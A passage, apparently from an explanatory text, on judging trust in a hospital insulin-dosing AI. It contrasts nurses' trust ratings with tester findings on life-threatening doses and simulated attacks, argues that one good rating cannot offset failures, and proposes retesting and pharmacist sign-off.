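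| Benevolence | The maker cares more about my patients than about sales. | 4.1 | How often it recommends the maker's insulin when a rival's is equally suitable | 45% to 55% | 51% |
| Safety | I would be surprised if it recommended a life-threatening dose. | 6.0 | Life-threatening doses when testers rerun 30,000 past cases | None | 18 |
| Security | An outsider could not alter its recommendations. | 5.8 | Simulated attacks that changed a dose | None of 200 | 5 |

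The system fails the standards for integrity, safety and security, even though the nurses' average rating across the five qualities is about 5.6, which looks reassuring. The nurses are most suspicious of the maker's benevolence, where the testers found no problem. The hospital should therefore not average the ratings or let a good result for ability compensate for the life-threatening doses.

The nurses' confidence in the system's safety is understandable. Eighteen life-threatening doses in 30,000 cases is a rate of six in 10,000. A nurse who gives ten doses a shift would encounter one about every 167 shifts, so few nurses would see one in their first month. But if the whole ward gives 200 doses a day, the system would recommend one about every eight days.

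They have even less basis for confidence in its security, because they have seen only ordinary shifts. If the rating stayed high after the hospital gave them the test results, the problem would be how they interpreted the evidence rather than their access to it.

The objective measures have limits too. A maker could recommend rival brands fairly and still neglect patients in other ways. The count of reported faults includes only the ones investigators discovered. The 200 attacks show that the system is vulnerable, but if all of them had failed, a more inventive attacker might still have succeeded.

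Someone who considers safety part of ability could put those two rows under one heading, but the system would still have to meet both standards to pass.

The maker would then have to fix the dosing errors and the security flaws, and the testers would repeat their work on the new version. Finding no life-threatening doses in 30,000 past cases would suggest a rate below about one in 10,000, but only for patients like those in the records. The hospital could therefore have a pharmacist approve every dose at first, as physicians do for Nolla's first 100 patients. At 200 doses a day, collecting equally strong evidence from live use would take 150 days without a life-threatening recommendation.
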